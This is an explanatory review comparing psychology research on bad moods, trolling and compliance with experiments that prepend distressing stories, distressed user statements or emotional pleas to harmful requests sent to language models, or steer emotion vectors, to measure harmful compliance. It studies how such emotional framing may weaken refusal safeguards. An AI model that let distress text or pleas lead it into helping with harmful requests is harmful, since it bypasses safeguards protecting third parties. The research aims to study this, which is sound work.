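# Negative emotion in prompts and harmful compliance in language models: how far findings on human mood carry over

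## What are mood induction and harmful compliance, and why compare them?

Mood induction is a procedure that puts people in a chosen mood so that psychologists can measure its effects. For example, participants might watch a sad film or fail a test, then play a gambling game or receive a request for help. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, take in text (the prompt) and produce text in reply. Developers train them to refuse requests for help with things such as fraud or weapons, and harmful compliance is when a model helps anyway. Since 2023, researchers have put frightening stories, pleas and expressions of despair into prompts and recorded what changed, and some have measured harmful compliance. These experiments look a lot like mood inductions, which raises the question of whether findings about people in bad moods can predict what a model will do.

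There is some reason to think they might. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a research summary from the company that makes the Claude models, points out that a model first learns by predicting enormous amounts of mostly human writing. Predicting it well takes some grasp of emotion, since an angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one. A model may therefore have learned the links between feeling and conduct that appear in human text. The question also matters in practice. *FreakOut-LLM* (Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) notes that people now use language models in emergency response, health care and crisis counselling, where distress is common, while developers build and test the safeguards under neutral conditions.

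### Mood, emotion and incidental affect

Psychologists separate mood from emotion by what the feeling is about, how long it lasts and how strong it is. Russell (2003), in *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, starts from core affect, the simple feeling of being well or badly off, energised or tired. In his running example, Alice meets a bear in the woods, and her fear is an emotion whose object is the bear. A mood is core affect that goes on for some time with no object, or only a vague one. Naranowicz (2022), in *Mood effects on semantic processes*, adds that moods are mild, change slowly and stay in the background, whereas emotions are short and fairly intense. The boundary is fuzzy, since Russell's definition sets no minimum duration and the feeling a short film clip produces in a laboratory probably lies somewhere between a mood and an emotion.

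Experimenters care more about whether the feeling is relevant to the decision. Lerner, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Emotion and Decision Making*, define incidental affect as a feeling that is present during a decision but has no proper bearing on it. Their example is someone who chooses between investments while dreading a speech. Fear of losing the money would be integral affect, because it comes from the decision itself, and an investor can justify taking it into account. Mood inductions are meant to produce incidental affect. A sad film gives viewers no reason to bet more or less, so if they bet differently from people who watched something neutral, the feeling is the likely cause.

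Two measurements, valence and arousal, describe most feelings reasonably well. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, from agony to ecstasy on Russell's map. Arousal is how activated or calm the feeling is, from sleep through alertness to frantic excitement. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and high in arousal. Sadness is unpleasant but low in arousal, and calm is pleasant and low in arousal. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, apply the same two measurements to language models, scoring each from −1 to +1.

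The labels on mood scales can be misleading. *There is no happiness in positive affect* discusses a common version of the map in which the axes are rotated by 45 degrees. In that version, "negative affect" means a feeling that is both unpleasant and activated, such as distress. A study that reports a rise in negative affect may therefore have measured mostly agitation and little gloom.

The two axes also miss some differences between emotions. Anger and fear are close together on them, yet Lerner and colleagues expect the two to push decisions in different directions because people interpret events differently when they feel each one. Angry people see a wrong that somebody chose to commit, while frightened people see an uncertain threat that nobody controls. If that is right, "negative emotion" covers several different treatments, and an experiment that induces fear cannot show how sadness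 would affect decisions.

### Putting people in a mood

Film clips are among the most effective methods of mood induction, according to earlier reviews cited in *How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states?* (Fernández-Aguilar, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues, 2019). Other experimenters ask participants to recall an event from their own lives, which is meant to reactivate the emotion that went with it, as *Use of autobiographical stimuli as a mood manipulation procedure* explains. In a third method, participants read and dwell on gloomy or cheerful sentences about themselves, called Velten statements after their originator. Experimenters also combine methods. In *Online validation of combined mood induction procedures*, Marcusson-Clavertz, Kjell and colleagues (2019) tested eight-minute sessions of video followed by music, which participants heard either with Velten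 statements or with their eyes closed.

False failure feedback works differently because the bad event happens to the participant. Researchers give people a test and tell them they did poorly, whatever their real score. A well-known experiment on online trolling also used a test to worsen people's mood.

Reading can also induce a mood. Lerner and colleagues describe a 1983 experiment in which Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky gave participants newspaper stories chosen to raise or lower their mood, then had them estimate how many people die of various causes. Reading is the closest of these methods to what a researcher can do with a prompt.

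Whatever the method, a comparison group usually gets an emotionally neutral equivalent, such as a nature documentary in place of a sad film. Experimenters also have to maintain the mood. In the learning experiment *What is in the feedback?*, participants went through the induction seven times in one session. The sad group relived a happy memory at the end so that they would not leave feeling low.

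A film meant to make people sad may only bore them, so experimenters add a manipulation check, a separate measurement of whether the induction changed mood as intended. *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?* describes a simple case in which one group watches a video meant to raise anxiety, and the experimenter then measures anxiety in that group and in a comparison group on a reliable scale. Without such a check, an experimenter who finds no effect of sadness cannot tell whether sadness has no effect or the participants never became sad.

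The check also has weaknesses. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* warns that people who have just recalled a bad event may report how they felt at the time rather than how they feel now. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018) argue in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* that a check can set off mental processes that would not otherwise have occurred. Participants may also guess what the experimenter hopes to find and report that, a problem psychologists call demand characteristics.

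### Refusal training and how a benchmark scores it

Developers build a chatbot in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text. During post-training, as Anthropic describes it, developers teach the model to play a character, usually an AI assistant, who is helpful, honest and harmless. Post-training includes refusal training. Broadly, developers present harmful requests, reward refusals or supply examples of them, and adjust the model's internal numbers to make refusal more likely. They can't cover every situation, so the model has to extend what it learned to requests and contexts that the training didn't include.

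The harmful compliance rate, which papers on attacks call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that a model helps with. To measure it, researchers send the model a fixed list of harmful requests and score each reply, normally with a second model as the judge. Kuznetsov and colleagues use AdvBench, a list of 520 such requests. Their judge receives the request and the reply, without the emotional text that came before them, and returns a yes or a no. Only unambiguous help counts as a yes, so vague answers and general discussion of a harmful topic count as a no.

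Other judges use different criteria. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counts a harmful request as answered when the reply gives substantive assistance. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses a judge that labels refusal and harm separately, so a reply can fail to refuse and still not comply. Its harmful label also covers replies that only begin to help or merely repeat the request. The same reply could therefore count as harmful in one paper and harmless in another, which makes rates from different papers hard to compare. The informative comparison is between prompts with and without the emotional text in the same experiment.

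Researchers often express that contrast as an odds ratio, which is the odds of harmful compliance in one condition divided by the odds in the other. A ratio of 1 means no difference. When harmful compliance is rare, an odds ratio can sound large even though the absolute change is small. For example, a rise from 2% to 4% gives an odds ratio of about 2, but amounts to one more harmful answer in every fifty requests.

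A yes-or-no score also ignores much of what a reply contains. *PsychoSafe* (2026) argues against treating refusal as a choice between full compliance and outright denial, since a model can acknowledge the need behind a request, explain the problem with the request and suggest something else. Emotional text might well change these parts of a reply without changing the score.

Harmless requests need testing too, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect record on harmful ones. Refusing or failing to answer a harmless request is called over-refusal. The benchmark XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble unsafe requests, much as asking how to kill a frozen computer program resembles asking about killing. Miao and colleagues count any reply without a substantive answer as over-refusal, including one that offers warm reassurance but ignores the question.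 Testing both kinds of request also shows whether a model has become more compliant in general. If a sad story makes it answer more harmful requests and more harmless ones, its judgement of harm may not have changed.

### Four ways emotion enters an experiment on a model

A researcher can place a distressing story ahead of an unrelated request. Kuznetsov and colleagues put the story in the system prompt, which is text that comes before the conversation and normally holds a developer's standing instructions. Their stories are first-person accounts of events such as a combat ambush, a hurricane or a home invasion. The harmful request follows as the user's message. For comparison, they use relaxing scenes, such as a tropical beach, and emotionally neutral texts about a two-chamber legislature and a vacuum cleaner.

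The user can also sound distressed. Miao and colleagues put a first-person statement of distress in front of a request and leave the request's wording unchanged. Human annotators and a second model reviewed a sample to make sure that the addition had not altered what the user wanted or how risky the request was. Here the emotion belongs to somebody in the conversation, and a model trained to be helpful has an obvious reason to respond to it. The nearest human situation is a stranger in tears asking a question. The person who answers may speak more gently without feeling any different.

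An emotional plea also offers the feeling as a reason to help. A user might write that a child will suffer unless the model explains how to get a controlled drug. This is persuasion, and any feeling it stirred in a human listener would be integral to the decision. Kuznetsov and colleagues distinguish their method from such attacks because the persuasion in an attack is part of the harmful request, whereas their stories don't argue for anything. "Distress text" is a useful term for emotionally negative text that neither asks for nor argues for anything harmful. It covers the stories and what distressed users write, but not the pleas.

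Steering bypasses the prompt by adding a vector to a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text, to test what the vector causes. An emotion vector is a direction in those numbers that corresponds to an emotion concept. To find such vectors, Anthropic's researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions, then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations. Sun and colleagues also steer along the valence and arousal axes. If steering has a human counterpart, it is a drug, and Russell lists stimulants and depressants among the things that alter core affect.

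Only the unrelated story closely resembles a human mood induction, since its emotional content has no bearing on the request and nobody in the conversation needs comfort. But human participants start their task after the sad film has ended, when only its effects remain, while a model answers with the whole story still in its input. System prompts also usually contain instructions for how a model should behave, so a first-person story in the system prompt could work as a role for the model to play.

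### What harmful compliance resembles in people

Three human outcomes are easy to confuse. Trolling means breaking the norms of a discussion without being asked to. Agreeing to a request means doing what someone else wants, and in mood experiments the request is typically harmless, such as a small favour. Taking a risk means accepting a chance of loss for a chance of gain, and it may involve no one else. A bad mood could easily affect these outcomes differently. For example, it might make someone more likely to insult strangers online but less likely to do anyone a favour.

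The human behaviour closest to harmful compliance is agreeing to a request, because the user asks and the model agrees or refuses. Harmful compliance also resembles trolling in that it breaks a norm. It is less like risk-taking, because a model that explains how to commit fraud risks nothing of its own, although a doubtful request does call for something like a judgement of risk to others. Theories of how mood affects risk-taking also conflict. *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories* describes one in which a bad mood leads people to gamble in the hope of feeling better, and another in which it makes them attend to dangers and hold back. The exact human equivalent would be an experiment in which people in a bad mood are asked to help with something wrong. Studies of trolling, favours and gambling each cover only part of that.

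### What transfer would require

The first requirement for a human finding to carry over is that the effect has the same direction in people and models. If a bad mood makes people less willing to agree to requests but distress text makes models more willing, the human finding predicts the opposite of what models do.

The effect must also depend on the kind of emotion in the same way as it does in people. If anger and sadness act differently on people, a model that reacted identically to angry and sad stories, or to any vivid story including a pleasant one, would not match the human pattern. Calm and neutral texts therefore matter as controls, and researchers can learn little from a single "negative" condition.

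The hardest requirement to meet is a comparable cause. Russell distinguishes Alice, who is upset, from the bear, which is upsetting. He treats noticing that something is upsetting as a "cold" process, which a person can go through without becoming upset. A model might likewise detect that a story is frightening and change its wording without entering a general state that would also shape its other behaviour. The story would then be acting as a surface cue. Kuznetsov and colleagues also raise the possibility that, if safety training used mostly neutral text, refusals might fail around distress text simply because it is unfamiliar. Equally unfamiliar cheerful text should then weaken refusals just as much, so this would not count as an effect of bad mood.

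For the cause to be comparable, a model needs only a state that functions as mood does in a person: it would arise from one thing, persist, and change how the model handles unrelated things afterwards. The model need not feel anything, and Anthropic and Kuznetsov and colleagues both set aside the question of whether models do. Without such a state, if a model's behavior shifted in the same direction as a person's, the match could be a coincidence of wording, and a researcher would have no grounds to expect it to hold when the prompt is rewritten.

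## Does a bad mood make ordinary people troll?

The best-known experiment on mood and online hostility suggests that a bad mood does make ordinary people troll, at least when they have just done badly on a test. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) asked whether trolling comes mainly from a few unusually antisocial people or whether circumstances can lead almost anyone to troll. They tested the effects of a bad mood and of seeing other people's trolling, then looked for the same patterns in 16 million comments on CNN.com.

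### The quiz and the comment thread

The researchers recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant took either an easy or a hard quiz, then joined an online discussion that opened with either ordinary comments or troll comments. This two-by-two design placed each person in one of four groups, so the researchers could estimate the effects of quiz difficulty and the opening comments separately and check whether the two reinforced each other.

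The researchers used the quiz to manipulate participants' mood. The easy and hard versions each had 15 logic, maths and word problems and a five-minute limit. For example, participants had to unscramble PAPHY ("happy") in the easy version and DEANYON ("annoyed") in the hard one, so these two questions differed in emotional content as well as difficulty. Participants then saw their score and whether it was above or below the "average", which the researchers had fixed at eight. The scores were real, unlike those in experiments with false feedback. Participants also believed that Mechanical Turk might later use the quiz as a qualification for work, so a low score could upset them even though it didn't affect their pay.

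People got 11.2 questions right on average in the easy version of the quiz and 1.9 in the hard one. To check whether the quiz had affected their mood, they were then given 65 questions from the Profile of Mood States, a standard questionnaire on which higher totals mean a worse mood. The hard-quiz group averaged 40.8 and the easy-quiz group 12.2. The experiment had no neutral quiz, but the easy-quiz average is close to a normal score for athletes, which suggests that the easy quiz left people in an ordinary mood. The hard-quiz group scored worse on all six mood scales (anger, confusion, depression, fatigue, tension and vigour), so the experiment can't show which of these feelings mattered.

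The researchers told participants that the second part tested a way of ranking comments. Participants read a short article arguing that women should vote for Hillary Clinton over Bernie Sanders in the 2016 Democratic primaries, and had to post at least one comment under a random username. In the troll condition, the first three comments were hostile. One called Clinton "a Wall Street sellout" and mocked the article's author as a role model for her daughter. The other condition opened with milder comments. Because one angry participant could turn a whole thread hostile, the researchers ran eight copies of the discussion in each condition.

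The 667 people who completed the experiment wrote 791 posts. Two experts, one of them an author of the paper, labelled every post without knowing which condition it came from. They counted a post as trolling if it was offensive, irrelevant or likely to provoke anger, whatever the writer intended. This broad definition covers swearing and personal attacks, as well as an off-topic remark that Ted Cruz had a good chance of becoming president.

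### How much difference the quiz made

The share of posts that counted as trolling was lowest after an easy quiz and ordinary comments, and almost twice as high after a hard quiz and troll comments.

| | Ordinary opening comments | Troll opening comments |
|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 35% | 47% |
| Hard quiz | 49% | 68% |

(The paper's running text swaps the 47% and the 49%, but its statistical model agrees with the arrangement here.)

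Cheng and colleagues analysed these results with a logistic regression that accounted for some people writing several posts. The coefficient for the hard quiz, which estimates the change in the log odds of trolling, was 0.64. This corresponds to an odds ratio of *e*^0.64, or about 1.9. The raw percentages yield a similar ratio. With ordinary opening comments, the odds of trolling were 35 to 65 (0.54) after the easy quiz and 49 to 51 (0.96) after the hard one, a ratio of about 1.8.

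The share of troll posts rose by 14 percentage points, or a factor of 1.4. The log-odds estimate has a standard error of 0.24, which implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 3.0 for the odds ratio, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure but its size is not.

Troll comments had a coefficient of 0.52, or an odds ratio of about 1.7. If bad mood and troll comments act independently, their coefficients add up to 1.16, which would raise the model's starting rate of 33% to about 61%. The researchers observed 68%. The interaction term, which captures any such excess, was not statistically significant (0.41, with a standard error of 0.33). The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that bad mood and troll comments increase trolling more together than one would expect from each alone, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a large extra effect.

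The researchers also measured hostility by counting negative words. On this measure, troll comments had a significant effect but the quiz did not. They suggest that word counts miss sarcasm and off-topic remarks. That may be right, but if so, some of the mood effect could come from careless posts by people who were tired and confused after a frustrating quiz. Separate rates for insults and irrelevant remarks would help settle this, but the researchers left the comparison of different kinds of trolling to future work.

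The researchers asked participants to comment but did not ask them to troll, so the experiment measures lapses of restraint, in which people post something they might otherwise have kept to themselves. To measure compliance, the researchers would have had to ask people to post an insult and count how many agreed. The odds ratio of 1.9 is therefore a poor guide to how often a person in a bad mood, let alone a language model, will go along with a harmful request.

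Participants also had to comment, whereas outside the experiment a person in a bad mood can close the page. The study shows what people in a bad mood write when they have to comment, but not whether a bad mood makes them more likely to join a discussion.

### What 16 million comments add

The CNN.com data come from people who chose to comment. Disqus, which hosted the site's discussions, supplied 16.5 million posts by about 865,000 users from December 2012 to August 2013. That was too many to label by hand, so the researchers treated a post as trolling if other users had flagged it, typically for abuse. Users flagged 3.5% of posts, and 26% of the flagged posts came from people with no flags in earlier discussions. This is consistent with ordinary users doing a fair amount of the trolling.

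The researchers had no measure of these users' moods, so they looked at things that tend to go with mood, such as the time of day and the day of the week. Earlier research on Twitter had found that people's language is most positive in the morning and at weekends. On CNN.com, flags were least common in the morning and most common in the evening, with a weekly peak on Monday. The same pattern appeared when the researchers compared each user's own posts at different times, but the difference was tiny. Posts drew flags 4.1% of the time between 6 am and noon, and 4.3% between 11 pm and 5 am. That is a difference of 0.01 standard deviations (*d*), and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small. People who comment at 2 am may also be tired or drunk, which is different from being in a bad mood.

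Carry-over between discussions was a larger effect. The researchers paired users who had never been flagged and had written the same number of posts. One user in each pair then wrote a post that was flagged, and the other did not. When they next posted in another discussion, 4.6% of the flagged users had that post flagged, compared with 2.1% of the others. Users who had only taken part in an exchange where someone else was flagged were also slightly more likely to be flagged afterwards than users who had not (2.2% against 1.7%). The risk was highest when a user posted again within five minutes of a flagged post, and it declined gradually as the gap grew.

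This pattern is what we would expect if a bad mood lasts for a while and then fades, but there are other explanations. A first flag may be the first visible sign of a bad temper, and matching people on their clean records can't rule that out. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the decline over time may also reflect self-control, since people with more of it may wait longer before posting again. In *Fail at life. Go bomb yourself*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, the researchers were more confident and described the persistence of negative mood as something they had discovered, although they had observed only the persistence of flags.

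They also built a model to predict which posts would be flagged. They scored it by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen flagged post above an unflagged one, so guessing would score 0.50. The model scored 0.53 with only the time of day and day of the week. It scored 0.60 with a user's recent record elsewhere and 0.74 with the preceding posts in the same discussion. The evidence that mood matters therefore comes mostly from the quiz, though the mood measures in the model were too indirect to show that mood matters less than context.

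### Later tests

No direct replication of the quiz experiment seems to exist. The closest later test is *Troll story* (Volkmer, Gaube and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered experiment, meaning the researchers filed their plan before collecting data. Its 1,026 German-speaking participants played Cyberball, an online ball-tossing game in which a program secretly controls the other players. Some participants received the ball ten times in 30 throws and others only once. Being left out like this usually lowers people's mood. Afterwards, the excluded participants reported no more desire to troll than the included ones (p = 0.37).

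This is only weak evidence against the idea that any unpleasant experience leads to trolling. Volkmer and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to troll, which few will admit. The average answer was 1.18 on a scale from 1 to 5, which left very little room to detect a difference between groups. The researchers point out that participants in the quiz experiment could act on an impulse at once, and that one short game with strangers may not have been upsetting enough. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people left out of a text-message conversation reported a worse mood and wrote more provocative messages. So the effect may depend on whether people have a chance to act, or on the kind of bad experience they have had.

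Personality also matters. In the same study, psychopathy and sadism scores each correlated at 0.42 with the immediate desire to troll. Mood could still have an effect, since a bad day could make most people somewhat more hostile while some remain far more hostile than others.

### Why failure might lead to hostility

One explanation is that unpleasant events prime aggression. *Chewing on It Can Chew You Up* (Bushman, Bonacci and colleagues, 2005) describes Leonard Berkowitz's theory that aggressive thoughts, feelings and impulses form a linked network in memory. In this theory, an unpleasant event produces negative feelings, which prompt tendencies both to fight and to flee. If the tendency to fight is active, the rest of the network becomes active too, and the person may be aggressive toward someone who had nothing to do with the event. Earlier experiments on such displaced aggression found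 a moderate average effect (*d* = 0.55).

In their first experiment, Bushman and colleagues used a procedure much like the hard quiz. They gave 42 students four minutes to solve 15 difficult anagrams while loud Stravinsky played. The experimenter then told each student that they had scored very poorly and that repeating the test would waste his time. For the next 25 minutes, some students wrote about themselves and how others treated them, while others wrote about neutral things such as the layout of a post office. Finally, all the students watched a research assistant read out trivia questions, either competently or badly, and rated her for a paid job. When she read badly, students who had written about themselves rated her more harshly than students who had written about neutral things. Negative feeling from the anagrams predicted harsher ratings only among students who had written about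 themselves.

This experiment is small, with 42 students spread over six conditions, although two further studies in the same paper found similar results. It suggests that a bad mood lasts only if something keeps it going. According to research that Bushman and colleagues cite, anger generally fades within ten minutes if people don't brood on it. In the trolling experiment, participants answered 65 questions about their feelings between the quiz and the discussion. Answering these questions may itself have kept them annoyed, the kind of side effect that Hauser and colleagues warn about.

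The theory also predicts an interaction, which the trolling experiment did not find. Bushman and colleagues expect a serious provocation followed by a minor annoyance to produce more aggression than the two would separately, partly because someone already upset may take an ambiguous slight as deliberate. The experiment is not a clean test of this prediction because it used three openly insulting comments rather than an ambiguous slight.

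Frustration at failing may matter more than mood in general. Przybylski, Deci and colleagues (2014), in *Competence-Impeding Electronic Games and Players' Aggressive Feelings, Thoughts, and Behaviors*, ran seven studies of games that make players feel incompetent. In some experiments, they gave a non-violent puzzle game more complicated controls or harder challenges. Across the studies, players who were made to feel incompetent had more aggressive feelings and thoughts and were more likely to behave aggressively, whether or not the game was violent. They attribute this to a frustrated need for competence, which a hard quiz would frustrate but a sad film would not. If they are right, "bad mood causes trolling" summarizes the quiz result too broadly, and the closest parallel in a language model would be repeated failure at a task rather than a gloomy story in the prompt.

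### Whether a bad mood weakens self-control

Cheng and colleagues favour an explanation that also involves restraint. Many readers may have had a hostile reaction to the article but known better than to post it, and a bad mood made them less able to hold back. A link between self-control and online behaviour has some experimental support. In *Self-control in Online Discussions*, Voggeser, Singh and Göritz (2018) first gave some participants a task meant to wear down their self-control, then timed how quickly participants could identify the colour in which a word appeared. Rested participants slowed down when the word was negative or taboo, but worn-down participants did not. The researchers infer that people sometimes write offensive things online because they fail to notice that the situation calls for restraint, though the study measured reaction times and did not examine anyone's posts.

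The idea that self-control wears down with use, known as ego depletion, has also done poorly in larger tests. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021) reports results from 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants. The effect was not statistically significant (*d* = 0.06), and the data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one of the modest size the researchers had specified. This undermines the method that Voggeser and colleagues used. It does less to undermine the claim that bad moods weaken restraint, because the laboratories taxed people's self-control and did not try to upset them. Still, it leaves that claim with little direct support in the case of trolling.

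### Taking a cue from other commenters

The evidence that people copy each other's trolling is better. The experiment randomly assigned participants to see troll comments or ordinary ones, so personality is unlikely to explain the difference in their behaviour. The CNN.com data also support the claim. A newcomer who wrote the fifth post in an exchange had a 2% chance of being flagged if none of the first four posts had been, 7% if one had, and 49% if all four had. This pattern also appeared when the researchers compared exchanges under the same article, so inflammatory articles may explain some of it but probably not all.

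Cheng and colleagues think that people read the existing comments as a sign of what is acceptable. Yet insulting comments also upset people. Rosenberg's survey experiment in *Incivility makes me angrier than uncivil disagreement* (2025) found that reading uncivil news comments increased anger and anxiety. *Sadness, Anger, or Anxiety* (2023), an observational study of Twitter, found that users who received toxic replies were more likely to express anger, anxiety and sadness. The trolling experiment can't separate the effect of seeing what is acceptable from the effect of being upset, because participants filled in the mood questionnaire before they saw any comments. If a language model added another insult to a thread of them, there would be a simpler explanation, which is that it learned to write by predicting what comes next.

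### Trolling to feel better

People may use hostility to improve their mood, whereas all of these accounts treat it as unintended. Bushman, Baumeister and Phillips (2001) persuaded some participants that venting anger is good for them, and these participants then responded more aggressively to insulting criticism than a control group did. The difference disappeared when participants took a pill that they believed would stop their mood from changing. According to In-Mind's *Anger Management*, the pill did nothing, and its supposed effect was to last about an hour. Participants had less reason to lash out if doing so could no longer make them feel better.

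The Psychologist describes a related experiment by David Chester and Nathan DeWall, which shows that retaliation can improve a bad mood. People who had received cruel feedback on an essay stuck pins in a virtual voodoo doll representing the person who gave the feedback. Their mood recovered to the level of people who had received kind feedback.

Adding a mood-freezing pill to the quiz experiment would help tell these explanations apart. If the hard quiz still increased trolling among people who thought their mood couldn't change, priming or weak restraint would be the more likely cause. If the increase disappeared, participants were probably trolling to cheer themselves up. In that case, a bad mood need not lead to bad behaviour in particular, since a person who wants to feel better might also help someone.

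## Does a bad mood make people more likely to do what they are asked?

On the whole, a bad mood makes people less likely to do what they are asked. A hard quiz made people troll more, but angry or gloomy people tend to do less when asked for a favour than people in a neutral or cheerful mood. In 1988 the psychologists Sandra Milberg and Margaret Clark found that happy people complied with requests more than people in a neutral mood, and angry people complied less. There are exceptions, some of them large. People who feel guilty agree to more, and so do people who have just had a fright that turned out to be nothing. Sadness can make people more or less likely to comply, perhaps depending on the favour.

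### Polite and rude requests in a library

Dolinski (2016), in *Techniques of Social Influence*, describes two experiments that the psychologist Joseph Forgas published in 1998. Forgas left large envelopes containing either funny cartoons or pictures of car accidents on the desks of a university reading room. After a reader had looked at the contents, a stranger asked for one or ten sheets of paper, either politely or rudely ("Give me ...").

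Readers cheered by the cartoons gave the stranger paper more often than gloomy readers did. Mood made practically no difference when the stranger asked politely, but cheerful readers granted rude requests much more often. They also judged the rude request more leniently, though both groups found the polite one equally polite.

This first experiment had no neutral envelope, so it can't show whether the accidents lowered compliance or the cartoons raised it. Readers also rated their mood only several minutes after the stranger's request, once a second researcher had told them the request was part of an experiment. The request or the disclosure could have changed how they felt.

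In the second experiment, the envelopes contained funny stories, accounts of people dying of cancer or, for a control group, information about the library. Forgas found the same pattern, and readers remembered the wording of rude requests better than the wording of polite ones.

### Adding up numbers as a favour

People can agree to help and then do very little. Berkowitz (1987), in *Mood, Self-Awareness, and Willingness to Help*, measured how much work people did. In his first experiment, 108 women students each read 50 Velten statements that were all cheerful, all gloomy or all neutral. The experimenter then said the study was over and asked them, as a favour, to add up columns of numbers for another project. Only 14 women refused, 8 of them from the gloomy group. In five minutes, the cheerful women completed 9.0 pages on average, the neutral women 6.8 and the gloomy women 5.7.

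Berkowitz's experiment is better evidence about good moods than bad ones, because the gloomy statements hadn't put people in a clearly worse mood than the neutral ones. Berkowitz also left out 36 women tested by a fourth experimenter, because a first look at the data indicated that she had failed to change their moods. He thought her friendliness had outweighed the statements. He may be right, but excluding people after looking at the data makes it easier to get a clean result.

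The second experiment was a better test of bad mood, because the sad group did report a worse mood than the other two. Sixty women spent 15 minutes writing about an event that had made them very happy, an event that had made them very sad, or the city of Des Moines, Iowa. When the experimenter asked for the same favour, the happy women added about 13 columns, the neutral women 7.1 and the sad women 2.2. Only three women refused, all of them among the 20 in the sad group, so counting only who agreed would have missed most of the effect.

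It is less clear that the feeling itself made the difference. Berkowitz counted the favourable and unfavourable things each woman wrote about herself in her essay. Both counts predicted how much she helped, and her mood rating did not improve the prediction. He suggests that people who have been thinking well of themselves want to live up to that view. He also admits that his methods changed mood by making people think happy or sad thoughts, so he could not separate the effects of the thoughts from those of the feelings. Experiments on language models have the same problem, since a sad story adds ideas to the prompt whether or not it creates anything like a mood.

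### Why gloomy people might refuse

Forgas explains the library results with his affect infusion model, a theory about when feelings influence judgement. According to the model, people respond to an ordinary request more or less automatically, so mood makes little difference. An odd or rude request makes them work out what is going on. To do that, they draw on memories and associations, and mood affects which of these come to mind.

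Some independent evidence supports that last step. Gordon Bower used hypnosis to put people in a joyful or gloomy mood and found that they more easily recalled childhood episodes that matched their mood. *The role of affect in social thinking and interpersonal behaviour* describes a similar effect on how people see each other. Happy and sad participants watched a video of themselves talking with a partner, and the happy ones saw more skilled behaviour and less awkwardness in both people than the sad ones did. A gloomy reader in the library might likewise have heard more hostility in "Give me ...".

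The model predicts that mood matters more when people think harder about a request. This is slightly surprising, because one might expect emotion to have more influence when people aren't thinking.

Forgas also argues that mood changes how carefully people think. His review *Don't Worry Be Sad* presents evidence that bad moods often lead to more attentive thinking, while other psychologists have found that good moods encourage mental shortcuts. If so, people in a bad mood might refuse a stranger's rude demand because they look at it more closely, not because they are against requests in general.

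We can't separate these explanations using the library experiments, because a rude request is both easy to read as hostile and reasonable to refuse. Testing a request that is oddly worded but has a very good reason behind it could help. If gloomy people read hostility into it, they should still refuse more often than others. If they are only being careful, they should notice the good reason and help about as often as anyone else.

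Work on flattery gives some support to the second explanation. Matovic and Forgas (2018), in *Mood effects on ingratiation*, report three experiments on attempts to win people over. People in a mildly bad mood used more flattery, conformity and self-promotion, and their messages were more effective than those from people in a good mood. A bad mood also made recipients more willing to accept realistic ingratiation. Response times and memory tests suggested that both senders and recipients thought longer and more attentively in a bad mood.

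These results count somewhat against the idea that gloom makes people suspicious of everyone. Closer attention apparently doesn't protect people from flattery, at least when the flattery is believable. But accepting a compliment takes no effort or sacrifice, and the results don't show that gloomy people would do more for the flatterer.

### Guilt

The evidence that an unpleasant emotion raises compliance is strongest for guilt. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effect of Guilt on Compliance* (Boster, Cruz and colleagues, 2016) combined 47 results and found an average correlation of 0.26, which rose to 0.35 after statistical corrections, including one for imprecise measurement. That is a moderate effect by the usual standards of social psychology.

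In the classic experiments, researchers trick people into thinking they have done harm. Dolinski describes one from 1966 by John Wallace and Edward Sadalla, in which an actor posing as a participant encouraged the real participant to play with a laboratory machine, which then flashed, smoked and smelled of burning cables. People who had "broken" the machine were more willing than a control group to join another study that involved electric shocks. In a 1969 experiment by Merrill Carlsmith and Alan Gross, participants thought they were giving someone either electric shocks or loud noises. The supposed victim then asked for help with a campaign to save California's sequoias. The shock group agreed more often than the noise group. People who had only watched the shocks were not keen to help, so sympathy for the victim is an unlikely explanation.

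An experiment by Brad Kelln and John Ellard (1999) casts doubt on the idea that guilty people comply because they feel bad. They led participants to believe that they had ruined a piece of equipment, then asked them to deliver envelopes around campus. Guilty participants took more envelopes than a control group. Participants whom the experimenter had forgiven and reassured took even more, although they presumably felt better. Those who lost their promised $4 had another reason to feel bad, yet they took fewer envelopes than the control group.

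Kelln and Ellard think people were trying to settle a debt to the experimenter, which forgiveness increased and losing the money cleared. Dolinski points out that this can't explain why guilty people also help strangers they have never harmed. Even so, the results don't fit a simple rule that feeling worse leads to more compliance.

The request may also have to relate to the offence for guilt to increase compliance. In an experiment by Nicolas Guéguen (2001), participants agreed to watch a stranger's bag with a package labelled as horse meat on top. A passer-by told them that people who eat horse meat should be ashamed. Afterwards, 70% of them signed a petition for animal rights, compared with 40% of a control group. For a petition on air pollution, 35% of the shamed participants signed, compared with 37.5% of the control group. If guilt made people more compliant in general, it should have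 increased signatures on the second petition too.

A more recent attempt to repeat the classic result was inconclusive. Dempsey and Mann (2017), in *Guilt, Shame, Sympathy, and Prosocial Behavior*, made some students' computers appear to crash, then invited all the students to fill in an extra questionnaire for a professor. Of the students whose computer had worked, 32% helped, compared with 48% of those whose computer had crashed when they were alone and 51% of those whose computer had crashed with someone else in the room. The differences were not statistically significant, but each group had fewer than 50 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The crash also did not make students feel noticeably guiltier. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their guilt at 1.7 after a crash and 1.6 without one. The experiment therefore can't show what guilt does, but it suggests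 that older methods of inducing guilt may not work as well as they used to.

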